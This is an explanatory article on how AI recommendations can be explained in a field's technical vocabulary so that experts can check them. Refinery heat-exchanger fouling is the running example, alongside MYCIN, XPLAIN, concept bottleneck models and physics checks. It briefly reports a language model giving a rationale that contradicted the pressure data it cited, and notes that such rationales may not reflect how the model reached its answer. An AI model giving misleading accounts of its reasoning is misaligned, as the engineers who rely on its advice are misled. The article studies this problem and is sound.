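# Explaining AI recommendations in a field's technical vocabulary, and testing whether experts can validate them

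## Recommendations, explanations and when to rely on them

AI systems advise engineers, weather forecasters and physicians on individual cases. A recommendation is what the system proposes, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or an action, and the person who receives it may accept or reject it. Many systems also offer an explanation, which is a stated reason to believe the recommendation. Researchers in computer science, human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and the specialist fields themselves ask whether these explanations help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones.

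A refinery warms crude oil before it enters the furnace by passing it through a network of heat exchangers, where hot product streams heat the crude through metal walls. Deposits build up on these walls, which engineers call fouling. As fouling gets worse, less heat reaches the crude and the furnace has to burn more fuel. Suppose monitoring software recommends taking one exchanger out of service for cleaning and gives fouling as the reason. The plant engineer cannot open a running exchanger to look, and no instrument measures fouling directly, so she has to infer it from temperatures, flows and pressures. The plant's controllers make this harder because they adjust the process to compensate for fouling, which hides part of its effect. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) focuses on this difficulty.

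A recommendation to clean a heat exchanger can be wrong even when the reason given, that the exchanger is fouled, is true. *Heat Exchanger Fouling and Cleaning Analysis for Complex Network* points out that exchangers at the front end of the network have little influence on the crude's final temperature, so cleaning even a heavily fouled one may not be worthwhile. Ishiyama, Juhel and colleagues (2019), in *Advanced Fouling Management Through Use of HTRI SmartPM*, calculated the effects of cleaning at a Total refinery in Normandy. Cleaning one pair of exchangers would increase the heat recovered by that pair by 7.86 megawatts, but the network as a whole would gain only 4.13, presumably because the exchangers downstream would then receive warmer crude and transfer less heat to it. For some other exchangers, the net benefit of cleaning was negative.

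If the engineer cleans an exchanger that did not need it, the plant pays for the work and loses the exchanger for perhaps a week. A mechanical clean can cost as much as US$70,000, according to Ishiyama, Pugh and Zettler (2023) in *Economic and Environmental Implications of Fouling in Crude Preheat Trains*. Where the pipework has no bypass, the crew must shut down a whole branch. The work can also be dangerous. In April 2010, seven workers died at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, while returning a bank of exchangers to service after cleaning. The exchanger that burst was in the parallel bank, which had kept running, and the US Chemical Safety Board found in *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) that hot, high-pressure hydrogen had severely weakened its steel. Cleaning did not cause that weakness, but so many people were near the exchanger because of the restart, a procedure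 with a long history of leaks and occasional fires.

At first, leaving a heat exchanger dirty costs less than cleaning it. *Data-Driven Fouling Detection in Refinery Preheat Train Heat Exchangers* estimates that one fouled exchanger loses about €12,000 and emits 175 tons of carbon dioxide over two months, while Ishiyama and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that one clean at Normandy costs €20,000. The loss grows once the furnace reaches its firing limit and the refinery has to process less crude. Lost throughput may account for about $0.95 billion of the $1–1.2 billion a year that Ishiyama and colleagues estimate fouling costs in US crude preheat trains. They also cite a Japanese refinery that cut its cleaning events from 20 to 10 and recovered more energy, so refineries can gain both from cleaning when it is worthwhile and from not cleaning when it isn't.

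### Forms of explanation

The simplest thing the software could add to its recommendation is a confidence score, such as "fouling, 90 per cent". In *Fast Bayesian equipment condition monitoring via simulation based inference*, Collett, Stasik and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated heat exchangers to convert temperatures and flows into probabilities for fouling, leakage and the severity of each. If a system's 90-per-cent diagnoses are right nine times in ten, the engineer can use the score to judge how much to doubt a diagnosis. But the score gives her nothing to examine when she suspects that a particular diagnosis is wrong.

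A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to the model's output. On the refinery screen, it might be a bar chart with a long bar for the hot stream's outlet temperature and a short one for the crude flow. For an image, software usually draws the attribution as a heatmap, which might colour the patch of a skin photograph that contributed most to a diagnosis of cancer. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) suggest in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a seminar on how to evaluate explanations, that such maps can expose a model that relies on some accidental feature of its training images. An attribution doesn't show whether the outlet temperature was too high or too low, or why either should mean fouling.

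The software could instead retrieve similar past cases and give an explanation such as "In March this exchanger showed the same pattern, and the crew found heavy deposits." Most engineers would recognise this kind of explanation, since they reason that way themselves. Its usefulness depends on whether the two cases are alike in the ways that matter, which the engineer has to judge. The software could also show a case that looks much the same but received the opposite diagnosis.

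A natural-language rationale is a prose justification written by a language model, and it might not reflect how the recommendation was produced. *S2S-FDD* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in industrial plant, includes an example of a bad rationale. A model diagnosed a blocked air line and cited a pressure reading as support, but a blockage would have raised the pressure, and the pressure had fallen. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, rejected that diagnosis because the air flow was rising, and cited a drop in water flow to zero as evidence of a blocked water line.

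A domain-grounded explanation gives its reasons in terms of the field's quantities, components and mechanisms, so that an expert can check them with the field's own methods. For the exchanger, the explanation might be that the hot stream leaves 12 degrees warmer than it would from a clean exchanger at the same flows, so less heat is crossing the wall, and that as much fluid leaves as enters, so a leak is not the cause. The engineer can test each statement against readings and a heat balance. *OperAItor* (2026), a system for operating chemical processes during faults, uses a similar form. Its language model may name only faults from a fixed catalogue, and for each one it must list the evidence for and against, and checks an operator could carry out to tell the candidates apart.

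These forms overlap, since a rationale in fluent prose can also be domain-grounded. The faulty rationale in *S2S-FDD* was at least easy to catch, because it mentioned a pressure that could be checked against the record. If the model had instead written that "the overall pattern is consistent with a blockage", nobody could have caught the fault that way.

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should be true of. Stumpf and colleagues ask for fidelity, more often called faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. At the same seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI argued that an explanation should show why the conclusion is valid and need not retrace the model's steps. Clark's standard seems more useful to the engineer deciding about one exchanger, since she wants to know whether it is dirty. Someone auditing the software before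 the plant adopts it also needs faithfulness, because a sound argument for one answer is little evidence of how the model will reach the next.

### Four outcomes

Whatever form the explanation takes, the recommendation is right or wrong and the engineer accepts it or rejects it.

| | Engineer accepts | Engineer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: she cleans an exchanger that was worth cleaning | Under-reliance: the exchanger stays dirty and the losses grow |
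| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: she pays for a needless shutdown | Appropriate reliance: the exchanger stays in service, as it should |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which a person's overall acceptance rate doesn't measure. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. An engineer who accepts them all without judging any makes 80 good decisions and over-relies 20 times. A colleague accepts 70 of the right recommendations and 5 of the wrong ones. If the only choice each time is whether to clean, rejecting the other 15 wrong recommendations brings the colleague's total to 85 good decisions. The colleague is better at discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is distinct from a general readiness to accept advice.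 If the colleague would have made fewer than 85 good decisions unaided, the colleague and the system have achieved complementary performance, meaning they do better together than either does alone.

The table leaves out what the engineer would have done anyway. Suppose she had already booked the cleaning crew when the recommendation arrived. Her acceptance lands in the top left cell, yet it is no evidence that she can judge the software. For this reason, as Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found in a review of 22 experiments, many recent studies record a person's own decision first, then show the advice, and count only the cases where the two differ. (The numerical measures built on this belong with the design of a test.)

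The two errors are not equally serious. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is worse for community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer can fall back on training, supervisors and peers, but one who accepts an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. The argument is persuasive where the fallback is good. At the refinery, rejecting a correct recommendation lets the exchanger keep fouling, and after enough months this becomes the more expensive error.

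The errors also vary greatly with circumstances. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with two AI partners. They missed 3.9 per cent of the opportunities for the AI to help them, and the AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of cases where they had started out right. But when one partner backed a team's wrong answer, the share of missed opportunities rose to 64.5 per cent.

### Trust matched to capability

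*Trust in automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See that researchers on AI advice still build on, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which trust influences but does not determine. An operator may trust a controller but lack the time to engage it, or may prefer manual control because she is confident in her own skill. A vendor whose recommendations engineers keep ignoring therefore may not solve the problem by increasing their trust in the product.

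Their examples include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. On a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust on the vertical axis, trust matches capability along the diagonal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and below it is distrust, which leads to disuse. A campaign to raise everyone's trust helps only the people who started below the diagonal.

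Trust that matches capability on average can still be too high or too low in particular cases. Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. If the fouling software is right 95 per cent of the time on some exchangers and 60 per cent on others, and the engineer trusts it about equally on all of them, her resolution is poor. They also add *specificity*, which has two senses. Trust can be specific to a function, as when the engineer believes the software's diagnoses but doubts its cleaning schedules, and it can change over time, as when she becomes warier in the week the refinery switches to an unfamiliar crude.

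A trusting temperament is not the problem. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7 per cent for the others. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. Their advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and includes showing the system's past performance and intermediate results. They acknowledge that the most capable algorithm may be one that no operator can follow, in which case a simpler, less capable one might produce better results overall.

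### Liking, understanding and deciding

People can like an explanation, understand the model better because of it, or make better decisions with it. Studies often conflate these effects, which need different measurements. A questionnaire can measure whether people like an explanation. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish between what people believe they understand and what they actually understand. Measuring actual understanding requires a test, such as asking the engineer to predict what the software would recommend if the crude flow fell by a fifth. Measuring whether people make better decisions requires comparing their decisions with the right answers.

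Any one of the three can easily occur without the others. Lee and See describe a study in which pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the features of explanations that accompanied correct answers differed from the features that people trusted. Understanding does not guarantee a good decision either. An engineer may know exactly how the software weighs outlet temperature and still clean the wrong exchanger, because someone left a bypass valve open without telling her and the software had no data on it. Another engineer who has no idea how the model works may reject the same advice after checking the valve.

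Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Of their 22 experiments, 20 tested novices. A refinery engineer has knowledge that novices lack and could in principle use it to catch a wrong reason, so results from novices, good or bad, may not apply to her.

### Language models as advisers

By 2026, language models give technical advice at or near specialist level on many tasks, but they still make mistakes. In chemical plants, they have mostly only advised. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) describes earlier language-model tools for fault diagnosis as advisers with no authority over setpoints or control loops, then gives a reasoning model supervisory authority over an entire running process. When the model only advises, an engineer can reject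 a wrong diagnosis before it affects the plant.

That judgement gets harder as the advice improves. Lee and See review experiments in which people who had several tasks to do alongside highly reliable automation missed its failures, while people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. The result held when the experiments were repeated with experienced pilots and with rare faults. An engineer who has received fifty correct cleaning recommendations, each with a well-written rationale, will find nothing in the style of the fifty-first to warn her if it is wrong. She has a better chance of catching an error if the rationale gives a specific temperature or flow that she can look up.

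## What an explanation in a field's own terms must contain

A temperature the engineer can look up helps, but an explanation can be specific in every detail and still give her no way to judge the advice. The builders of medical expert systems discovered this in the 1970s. An expert system is a program that applies knowledge people have written down for it, usually as if/then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford University program, used hundreds of these rules to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics, and physicians could ask it for its reasons.

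### Rules without reasons

*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a consultation about a patient with meningitis. MYCIN asked whether the patient was a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The physician typed WHY, and MYCIN printed the rule it was working on, which was that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced the rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third produced the rule that if the patient has bacterial meningitis and is taking corticosteroids, and only circumstantial evidence is available, then the organism may be *E. coli* (with a certainty of 0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* (0.1).

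These explanations were faithful, since MYCIN printed the rules it was using, but they didn't tell the physician why steroids should point to *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to bacteria that normally live in the body. MYCIN could not print this because nobody had put it in the program, which reached good diagnoses without it.

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and was soon puzzled by its rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight. He knew what all the words meant, he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), but he couldn't see why the rule was correct. The rule left out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician needs to know this to judge when to break the rule, such as when a child has a dangerous infection and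 there is no other drug to try.

The gap became a practical problem when Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. When he asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, they often could not. The order of the questions was also hard to justify, because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order. If a student asked why alcoholism came up before steroids, the true answer was that rule 535 comes before rule 543.

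In NEOMYCIN, a reworked system, Clancey separated the strategy for asking questions from the medical facts, which made it possible to explain why a question comes when it does. For example, one strategic rule is to pursue unusual causes if there are any, and a separate classification of diseases lists the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. To explain the medicine, he wrote a program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in an infection: organisms enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. Alcoholism, for instance, lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. The evidence in a rule usually supported only one of these steps, and the reader had to supply the others. Fouling is similar, since a warm outlet is evidence that less heat is crossing the wall, but not direct evidence of deposits.

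Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, tackled the same problem in a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is only slightly higher than its helpful one. The original program explained itself by translating its code into English. Its explanations for physicians included setting "the factor of reduction due to myxedema to 0.67" and several steps that were only record-keeping. When medical students and fellows tried the program in 1979, one asked why it recommended a temporary reduction in the dose. The code didn't contain the reason, so William Swartout, who was sitting in, explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

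Swartout's solution was to have a second program, XPLAIN, write the adviser and record the reasons for what it wrote. He gave XPLAIN a causal model of the heart, in which low potassium, high calcium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a fatal rhythm. He also gave it general principles of treatment. One was to give a patient less of a drug if the patient has a finding that makes the drug's dangerous effect worse. XPLAIN searched the causal model for findings that fitted this principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. When a physician asked why the adviser had asked for the potassium level, XPLAIN could print the causal chain.

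XPLAIN's justifications matched its code because it derived both together. Swartout contrasts this with text that a programmer writes separately, which can stop matching the program as soon as someone changes either one. A rationale written by a language model has a similar weakness if a different model made the diagnosis. However, XPLAIN's causal links contained no numbers, and the developer had to supply any constants, so it could presumably justify a lower dose but not the size of the reduction.

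Clancey, Davis and Shortliffe, writing about MYCIN, expected that experts would be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions. Swartout thought it equally important that an explanation could show when a program was being pushed beyond its expertise. Reciting rules may be enough to win acceptance, but a physician trying to recognize when the program is beyond its expertise needs the causal knowledge behind those rules.

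### From causes to requirements

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation shows why this knowledge matters. According to a review of his book *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Woodward holds that the possibility of intervention is essential to causation and explanation. To explain an effect is to identify what it depends on, and so what would happen if the cause were different. Suppose a plant's height is $a_1$ times its water plus $a_2$ times its fertiliser, plus some unknown influences. This equation is not a law of nature, and it would fail in a flood. But if it correctly predicts how much taller the plant would grow with a little more water, it explains something about the height.

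Furnace fuel use rises as exchangers foul, so software could use it to predict fouling. Burning less fuel would not remove the deposits, but removing the deposits would make the hot stream leave cooler. The deposits therefore explain the warm outlet, while fuel use does not explain the deposits. A feature attribution can't make this distinction because it describes how the model's output would change if an input number changed, and the engineer wants to know how the plant would respond to a physical change. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that "explanation" in AI research generally refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

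Several requirements follow from Woodward's account and from the failures of the medical systems. The terms in an explanation must refer to something measurable. During Swartout's trials, the program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, and a student couldn't tell whether "stable" included kidneys that were abnormal but not changing. XPLAIN did not address this kind of confusion. "Thermal performance" is just as unclear until someone specifies the instrument or calculation it comes from.

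An explanation that cites a measurement must give its value, unit and normal range. One MYCIN rule sorted the protein level in spinal fluid into five bands and gave each band up to four certainties for different types of meningitis. An expert described a simpler rule, in which a level below 40 suggested a viral infection to him and a level above 100 suggested a bacterial or fungal one or tuberculosis. The refinery engineer can learn little from an outlet temperature of 182 °C until she knows that a clean exchanger would give 170 °C under the same conditions and that the temperature normally varies by about 3 degrees.

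The explanation also needs a mechanism that leads from the cause to the symptom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out, a randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Giving the mechanism means describing the steps between the drug and its effect. Philosophers disagree about how much detail to include. Carl Craver wants as much relevant detail as possible, while Michael Strevens would drop anything that makes no difference to whether the effect occurs. Strevens's rule seems better suited to a cleaning decision, because the engineer needs the link between deposits and a warmer hot stream but doesn't need the chemistry of the deposits until she has to choose a solvent.

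However, a mechanism can be satisfying but false, so an engineer who accepts one because it is familiar has not yet checked it. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey notes that research has discredited this explanation, although it is still a good way to remember the rule.

An explanation should name the other possible causes and the evidence that rules them out. A rash of tiny bleeding spots suggests the bacterium *Neisseria*, but leukaemia can cause the same rash, so MYCIN's rule applied only to patients without leukaemia. If a heat exchanger's hot stream seems to leave too warm, the cause could be deposits, an open bypass or a faulty thermometer. If the explanation mentions only deposits, the engineer has to think of the others herself.

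The operating conditions matter because a claim that is true in one state of the plant may be false in another. The first three conditions in MYCIN's steroids rule likewise restricted it to cases of bacterial meningitis with only circumstantial evidence. At the refinery, if a controller is holding the hot stream's outlet temperature constant by adjusting a flow, the engineer has to look for signs of fouling in that flow rather than in the temperature.

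An explanation should also have consequences that someone can check. Clancey gives the example of a physician who finds a mouth bacterium in a patient's heart and asks about recent dental work. If fouling is the cause at the refinery, cleaning should bring the hot outlet back to about 170 °C, but the engineer can test this only after paying for the cleaning. A more useful prediction is that the pressure drop across the exchanger should have risen, because deposits thick enough to slow heat transfer will often narrow the tubes too.

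The last requirement is a link to what the model computed. Afroogh and colleagues would abandon after-the-fact explanations of opaque models and have experts verify the predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. This works well when outcomes can be observed quickly and cheaply, as with tomorrow's weather. An engineer who would have to shut down an exchanger to see whether a prediction is right needs something to check beforehand. It also helps her to know which readings the model used, because she can then check the prediction independently against readings it did not use. Separate tests of faithfulness are needed to determine whether the model uses the quantities named in its explanation.

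Clancey later became less confident that a justification could settle whether a rule was right. In his 1993 notes, he argues that people can find any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. He suggests treating a justification as a design rationale, which records what went wrong when the previous version was used. On that view, a plant should expect to revise its list of rival causes whenever a crew opens an exchanger and finds it clean.

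### One rationale against the list

Suppose the monitoring software prints this:

> Recent operating data indicate significant fouling in exchanger E-104. The outlet temperature has risen well above its expected level, consistent with deposits on the tube walls. Other causes are unlikely. Cleaning will restore thermal efficiency.

It reads like the work of a competent engineer, and some of it may be true.

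| Requirement | What the rationale offers | Does it meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable terms | "Outlet temperature", but not of which stream | Only in appearance |
| Values, units and normal ranges | "Well above its expected level" | Only in appearance |
| Mechanism | Deposits, but not how they change the temperature | Partly |
| Rival causes and evidence against them | "Other possible causes", with no names or evidence | Only in appearance |
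| Operating conditions | Nothing | No |
| Checkable consequences | "Restore thermal efficiency", by an unstated amount | Only in appearance |
| Link to the computation | "Recent operating data indicate" | Only in appearance |

The worst of these faults is that the rationale doesn't say which stream's outlet temperature rose. Fouling makes the hot stream leave warmer and the crude leave cooler, so a rise at the crude's outlet would be evidence against fouling.

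A better version would state that the hot stream leaves E-104 at 182 °C, whereas with the same flows and inlet temperatures it would leave a clean exchanger at 170 °C, give or take 3. Deposits would explain the difference because they slow heat transfer to the crude. An open bypass could also explain it, but the valve position reads shut. A faulty thermometer is unlikely because the hot stream loses as much heat as the crude gains. No controller is holding the outlet temperature. The model used temperatures and flows but not the pressure drop, which should be above normal if the diagnosis is right. This version could be wrong in half a dozen places, and the engineer can check all of them.

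### Finding the vocabulary for a plant

Someone still has to decide which quantities and components the explanation should mention. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, developed a method for this after observing how people find faults in equipment. According to *function abstraction and meaning implications for sensemaking* (2017), he noticed that they moved between the purpose of the whole system and the details of its parts, and used the purpose to make sense of the details. His abstraction hierarchy describes the same system at five levels. Each level is a means to the one above it, so a reader can move up to learn why something is there and down to learn how it works.

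For the refinery's heat exchangers, the top level is their functional purpose, which is to deliver hot crude to the furnace and save fuel. The second level, abstract function, is the balance of mass and energy across the network. The third, general function, covers processes such as heating, pumping and bypassing. The fourth, physical function, covers the particular exchangers, pumps and valves and what each can do. The bottom level, physical form, includes the layout of the pipes and the deposits on the tubes.

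Surfing Complexity's *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (2022) observes that people describe how a system should work from the top down and explain a fault from the bottom up. A full explanation of fouling therefore starts with deposits on the tubes. The deposits make E-104 conduct heat less well, so it transfers less heat, the crude gains less energy and the furnace burns more fuel. An explanation that stops at E-104 leaves out the links to the crude and the furnace, and those links are weak for an exchanger at the front of the network. To find the right vocabulary, an analyst can list the measurable quantities at each level and check that every link between levels has at least one.

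Kim Vicente and Rasmussen built on the hierarchy in ecological interface design, an approach to control-room displays. It aims to show the constraints that govern a plant, so that operators can see when something violates them, and to support slower reasoning about problems that look unfamiliar. They demonstrated it on a thermal-hydraulic system, in which water carries heat. A display for the refinery might show the heat lost by the hot stream and the heat gained by the crude as two bars that should be the same length. An engineer could then see the mismatch caused by a faulty thermometer without doing the calculation, and a software explanation that mentioned "heat lost by the hot stream" would refer to something already on her screen.

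*Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* argues, with examples from power plants, that the hierarchy has methodological and conceptual problems, and that its five levels and the relations between them are only vaguely defined. Two analysts could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a bypass is a general function or a physical one. This vagueness matters little if the aim is a list of terms that engineers recognise, but it matters more if software is supposed to reason from the hierarchy automatically.

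### Concept bottleneck models

Once the vocabulary exists, developers can build a model that has to use it. A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first function, $g$, turns the raw input $x$ into estimates of named concepts, and the second, $f$, turns those estimates into the answer:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the answer might be a grade of arthritis. For the exchanger, $x$ could be a week of sensor readings. The concepts could be $c_1$, how many degrees the hot outlet is above its clean value, and $c_2$, which is 1 if the bypass is open and 0 if it is shut. Suppose $f$ computes the score $0.25c_1 - 2.5c_2 - 1$ and recommends cleaning whenever the score is above zero.

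When the outlet is 12 degrees too warm and the bypass appears shut, the score is 2 and the model recommends cleaning. The engineer inspects the exchanger and finds the bypass open. She changes $c_2$ to 1, the score falls to −0.5, and the model no longer recommends cleaning. She couldn't correct the model this way with a heatmap, because the highlighted regions are not quantities she can overwrite.

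However, the concepts may not mean what their labels suggest. Developers often train $g$ and $f$ together, which rewards $g$ for passing on anything that improves the final answer. For example, $g$ might estimate $c_2$ as 0.03 for one exchanger and 0.07 for another. Both values look like "shut", but $f$ uses the difference to tell which exchanger it is and how often crews have cleaned it in the past. This is called leakage, because a concept's value carries information about something else. If the engineer corrects 0.07 to 0, she also removes the information $f$ was using, so the recommendation may get worse even though her correction is right.

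Developers can reduce leakage by training $f$ on the true concept values instead of $g$'s estimates, or by forcing yes-or-no concepts to be exactly 0 or 1. Either can make the model less accurate if the list of concepts leaves out something the answer depends on, which is also when leakage improves accuracy most. The design also requires someone to label the concepts in the training cases. It doesn't guarantee a mechanism, because the weights in $f$ may reflect what crews happened to do, and $g$ can remain as opaque as any other network.

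### Attributions on named parts

Another approach keeps an ordinary model but maps its attributions onto parts that engineers recognise. Son, Sugiura and colleagues at Siemens did this for the bare metal body of a car in *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (2026). As the body vibrates, it can bend or twist, or its floor or roof can "pump" up and down. Simulations represent each car's body as a different mesh of many small elements. The team grouped these elements into named regions, such as pillars, rails and side sills, and connected regions that touch, mirror each other or share loads.

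Their model could then apply what it learned from one car to another. Trained on a single reference car, it identified 81.6 per cent of the detailed vibration types in a test set covering four cars. Adding only nine, two and five labelled examples from the other three cars raised this to 98.7 per cent. The attributions fell on regions an engineer might expect: the connections between pillars and sills for twisting, rails and pillars for bending, and the floor or roof for pumping.

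This shows an engineer where to look, in words she already uses. It doesn't show how much each region moved, whether that was unusual, or what else could have produced the same pattern. The model calculates some quantities with physical meaning, such as the share of vibration energy in the floor, but it combines them with a learned representation of the whole body and isn't constrained to rely on them.

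A second model by Son and colleagues predicted the air pressure and friction on a car's surface from about 10,000 flow simulations. The attributions highlighted the front of the car, where the air comes to a stop, and the rear, where it separates from the body. The team also stated some of the model's operating conditions. The model covers only steady flow, and its accuracy drops when the wind comes from well off to one side or the spoiler differs substantially from those in the training data. A warning about these limits would be worth printing beside every prediction.

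Acting on an attribution gives better evidence that it has found a cause. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) describes research that used SHAP, a method from game theory for dividing a prediction among its inputs, to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow. The researchers then trained a controller to minimise the mechanisms responsible for drag, and this worked better than training it to reduce drag directly. This experiment is close to the test that Woodward's account calls for, although it supports only the attribution for that flow, not attributions in general. Vinuesa and colleagues also warn that attribution maps can create a false sense of understanding.

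### Equations and surrogates

An equation can show the engineer how the quantities depend on each other. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. One tool, PySR, builds formulas out of simple operations and trades accuracy against complexity. Another, SINDy, starts with a list of candidate terms $\Theta(x)$ and looks for the fewest that describe how a system changes over time:

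$$\dot{x} = \Theta(x)\,\xi,$$

where most of the coefficients in $\xi$ are zero.

Suppose the search finds that the thermal resistance $R$ of the deposits follows $dR/dt = a - bR$. The constant $a$ is the rate at which material settles, and $bR$, which increases as the deposits grow, is the rate at which the flow carries it away. The engineer can check the units of both coefficients. She can also see that $R$ should level off at $a/b$, and compare that limit with the exchanger's history. If $b$ came out negative, the deposits would grow faster and faster, and she would have good reason to distrust the fit.

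Vinuesa and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy for a formula like this, and point out that Kepler's ellipses were less accurate than Ptolemy's system but led to better physics. That trade-off suits research, but it may not suit plant operators deciding whether to clean this month, if the less transparent model is right more often. Short equations can also mislead. If operators always increase the flow when fouling is bad, even an elegant formula may make higher flow look like a cause of fouling.

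Engineers who can't replace an opaque model may approximate it with a surrogate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the word. In engineering, a surrogate is a fast model trained to imitate a slow simulation, and it may itself be opaque. In research on explanation, it is a simple model that imitates a complicated one so that people can understand it. A refinery could have both, with a network imitating a heat-transfer simulation and a small decision tree imitating the network. An engineer reading the tree would then be relying on two approximations, or three if the simulation is itself inaccurate.

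A developer can measure how closely the tree agrees with the network over the plant's usual range of flows, and agreement to within half a degree may be enough for a cleaning decision. Afroogh and colleagues object that the simple model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because a completely faithful one would make the complicated model unnecessary. Their objection goes a little too far for the usual range of flows, but it has more force outside that range, where an engineer is most likely to want an explanation.

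Palar and colleagues identify inputs that move together and systems that change over time as two further difficulties for engineering data. Both are common at refineries. If the crude flow and the hot flow usually rise together, an attribution method may divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily, or test the model on combinations that the plant never produces. Fouling also builds up over months, so today's outlet temperature may be due to a batch of crude that the refinery processed in spring.

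*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifying that a model has learned a concept people already have in mind from discovering one they don't. Concept bottlenecks suit verification, and symbolic regression suits discovery. Neither will produce the list of rival causes for a warm outlet, since a model can't include a stuck valve that appears nowhere in its data or vocabulary. An engineer has to write that list, much as someone had to tell MYCIN's programmers that leukaemia can cause a rash.

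## How an engineer can check a recommendation against physics

When an AI explains a recommendation in a field's own terms, an expert can validate it, which means judging whether the recommendation and its stated reasons are right on grounds other than the AI's word. An experienced engineer can do this in at least eight ways. She can check the units, the mass and energy balances, the sign and size of an effect, the behaviour in limiting cases, and the order of events. She can also look for rival causes, do her own calculation, and take one more measurement.

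*Sensemaking of physics equations* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that judging an equation requires an expectation formed independently of it. The same is true when an engineer judges a diagnosis made by software. If she reads that a heat exchanger is fouled and then decides that its outlet looks warm, her expectation came from the software. It is safer to work out what a clean exchanger would do before reading the explanation.

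### A clean exchanger

A crude preheat network is too complicated for a short calculation, so take a single exchanger that cools oil with water. The two streams flow in opposite directions (counter-flow) on either side of a wall with an area of 20 m². When the wall is clean, 10 kg/s of oil cools from 120 to 90 °C, and 6 kg/s of water warms from 30 to 53.9 °C. A kilogram of this oil gives up 2.0 kJ for each degree it cools, and a kilogram of water takes up 4.18 kJ for each degree it warms. The heat flow on each side is therefore

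$$Q_{\text{oil}} = 10 \times 2.0 \times (120-90) = 600\ \text{kW}, \qquad Q_{\text{water}} = 6 \times 4.18 \times (53.9-30) \approx 600\ \text{kW}.$$

The temperature difference between the streams drives this heat through the wall. It is 66.1 degrees at the end where the oil enters and 60 at the other end. Engineers average the two with a formula called the log-mean temperature difference:

$$\Delta T_{\text{lm}} = \frac{66.1-60}{\ln(66.1/60)} \approx 63.0\ \text{K}.$$

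The overall heat transfer coefficient, $U$, is the heat that crosses each square metre of wall for each degree of difference:

$$U = \frac{Q}{A\,\Delta T_{\text{lm}}} = \frac{600{,}000}{20 \times 63.0} \approx 476\ \text{W/m}^2\text{K}.$$

### The same exchanger with deposits

Some months later, with the same flows and inlet temperatures, the oil leaves at 98 °C and the water at 47.5 °C. The monitoring software recommends cleaning and gives the cause as deposits with a thermal resistance of 0.0011 m² K/W.

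The units are right, because a resistance to heat flow should have the units of $1/U$. This check takes seconds, but people still skip it. *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013) describes an exam in which no student spontaneously checked the answer to one part, although a units check could have alerted 33 per cent of the 40 students to a mistake. But a wrong number can have the right units, so a resistance of 0.011 would also have passed.

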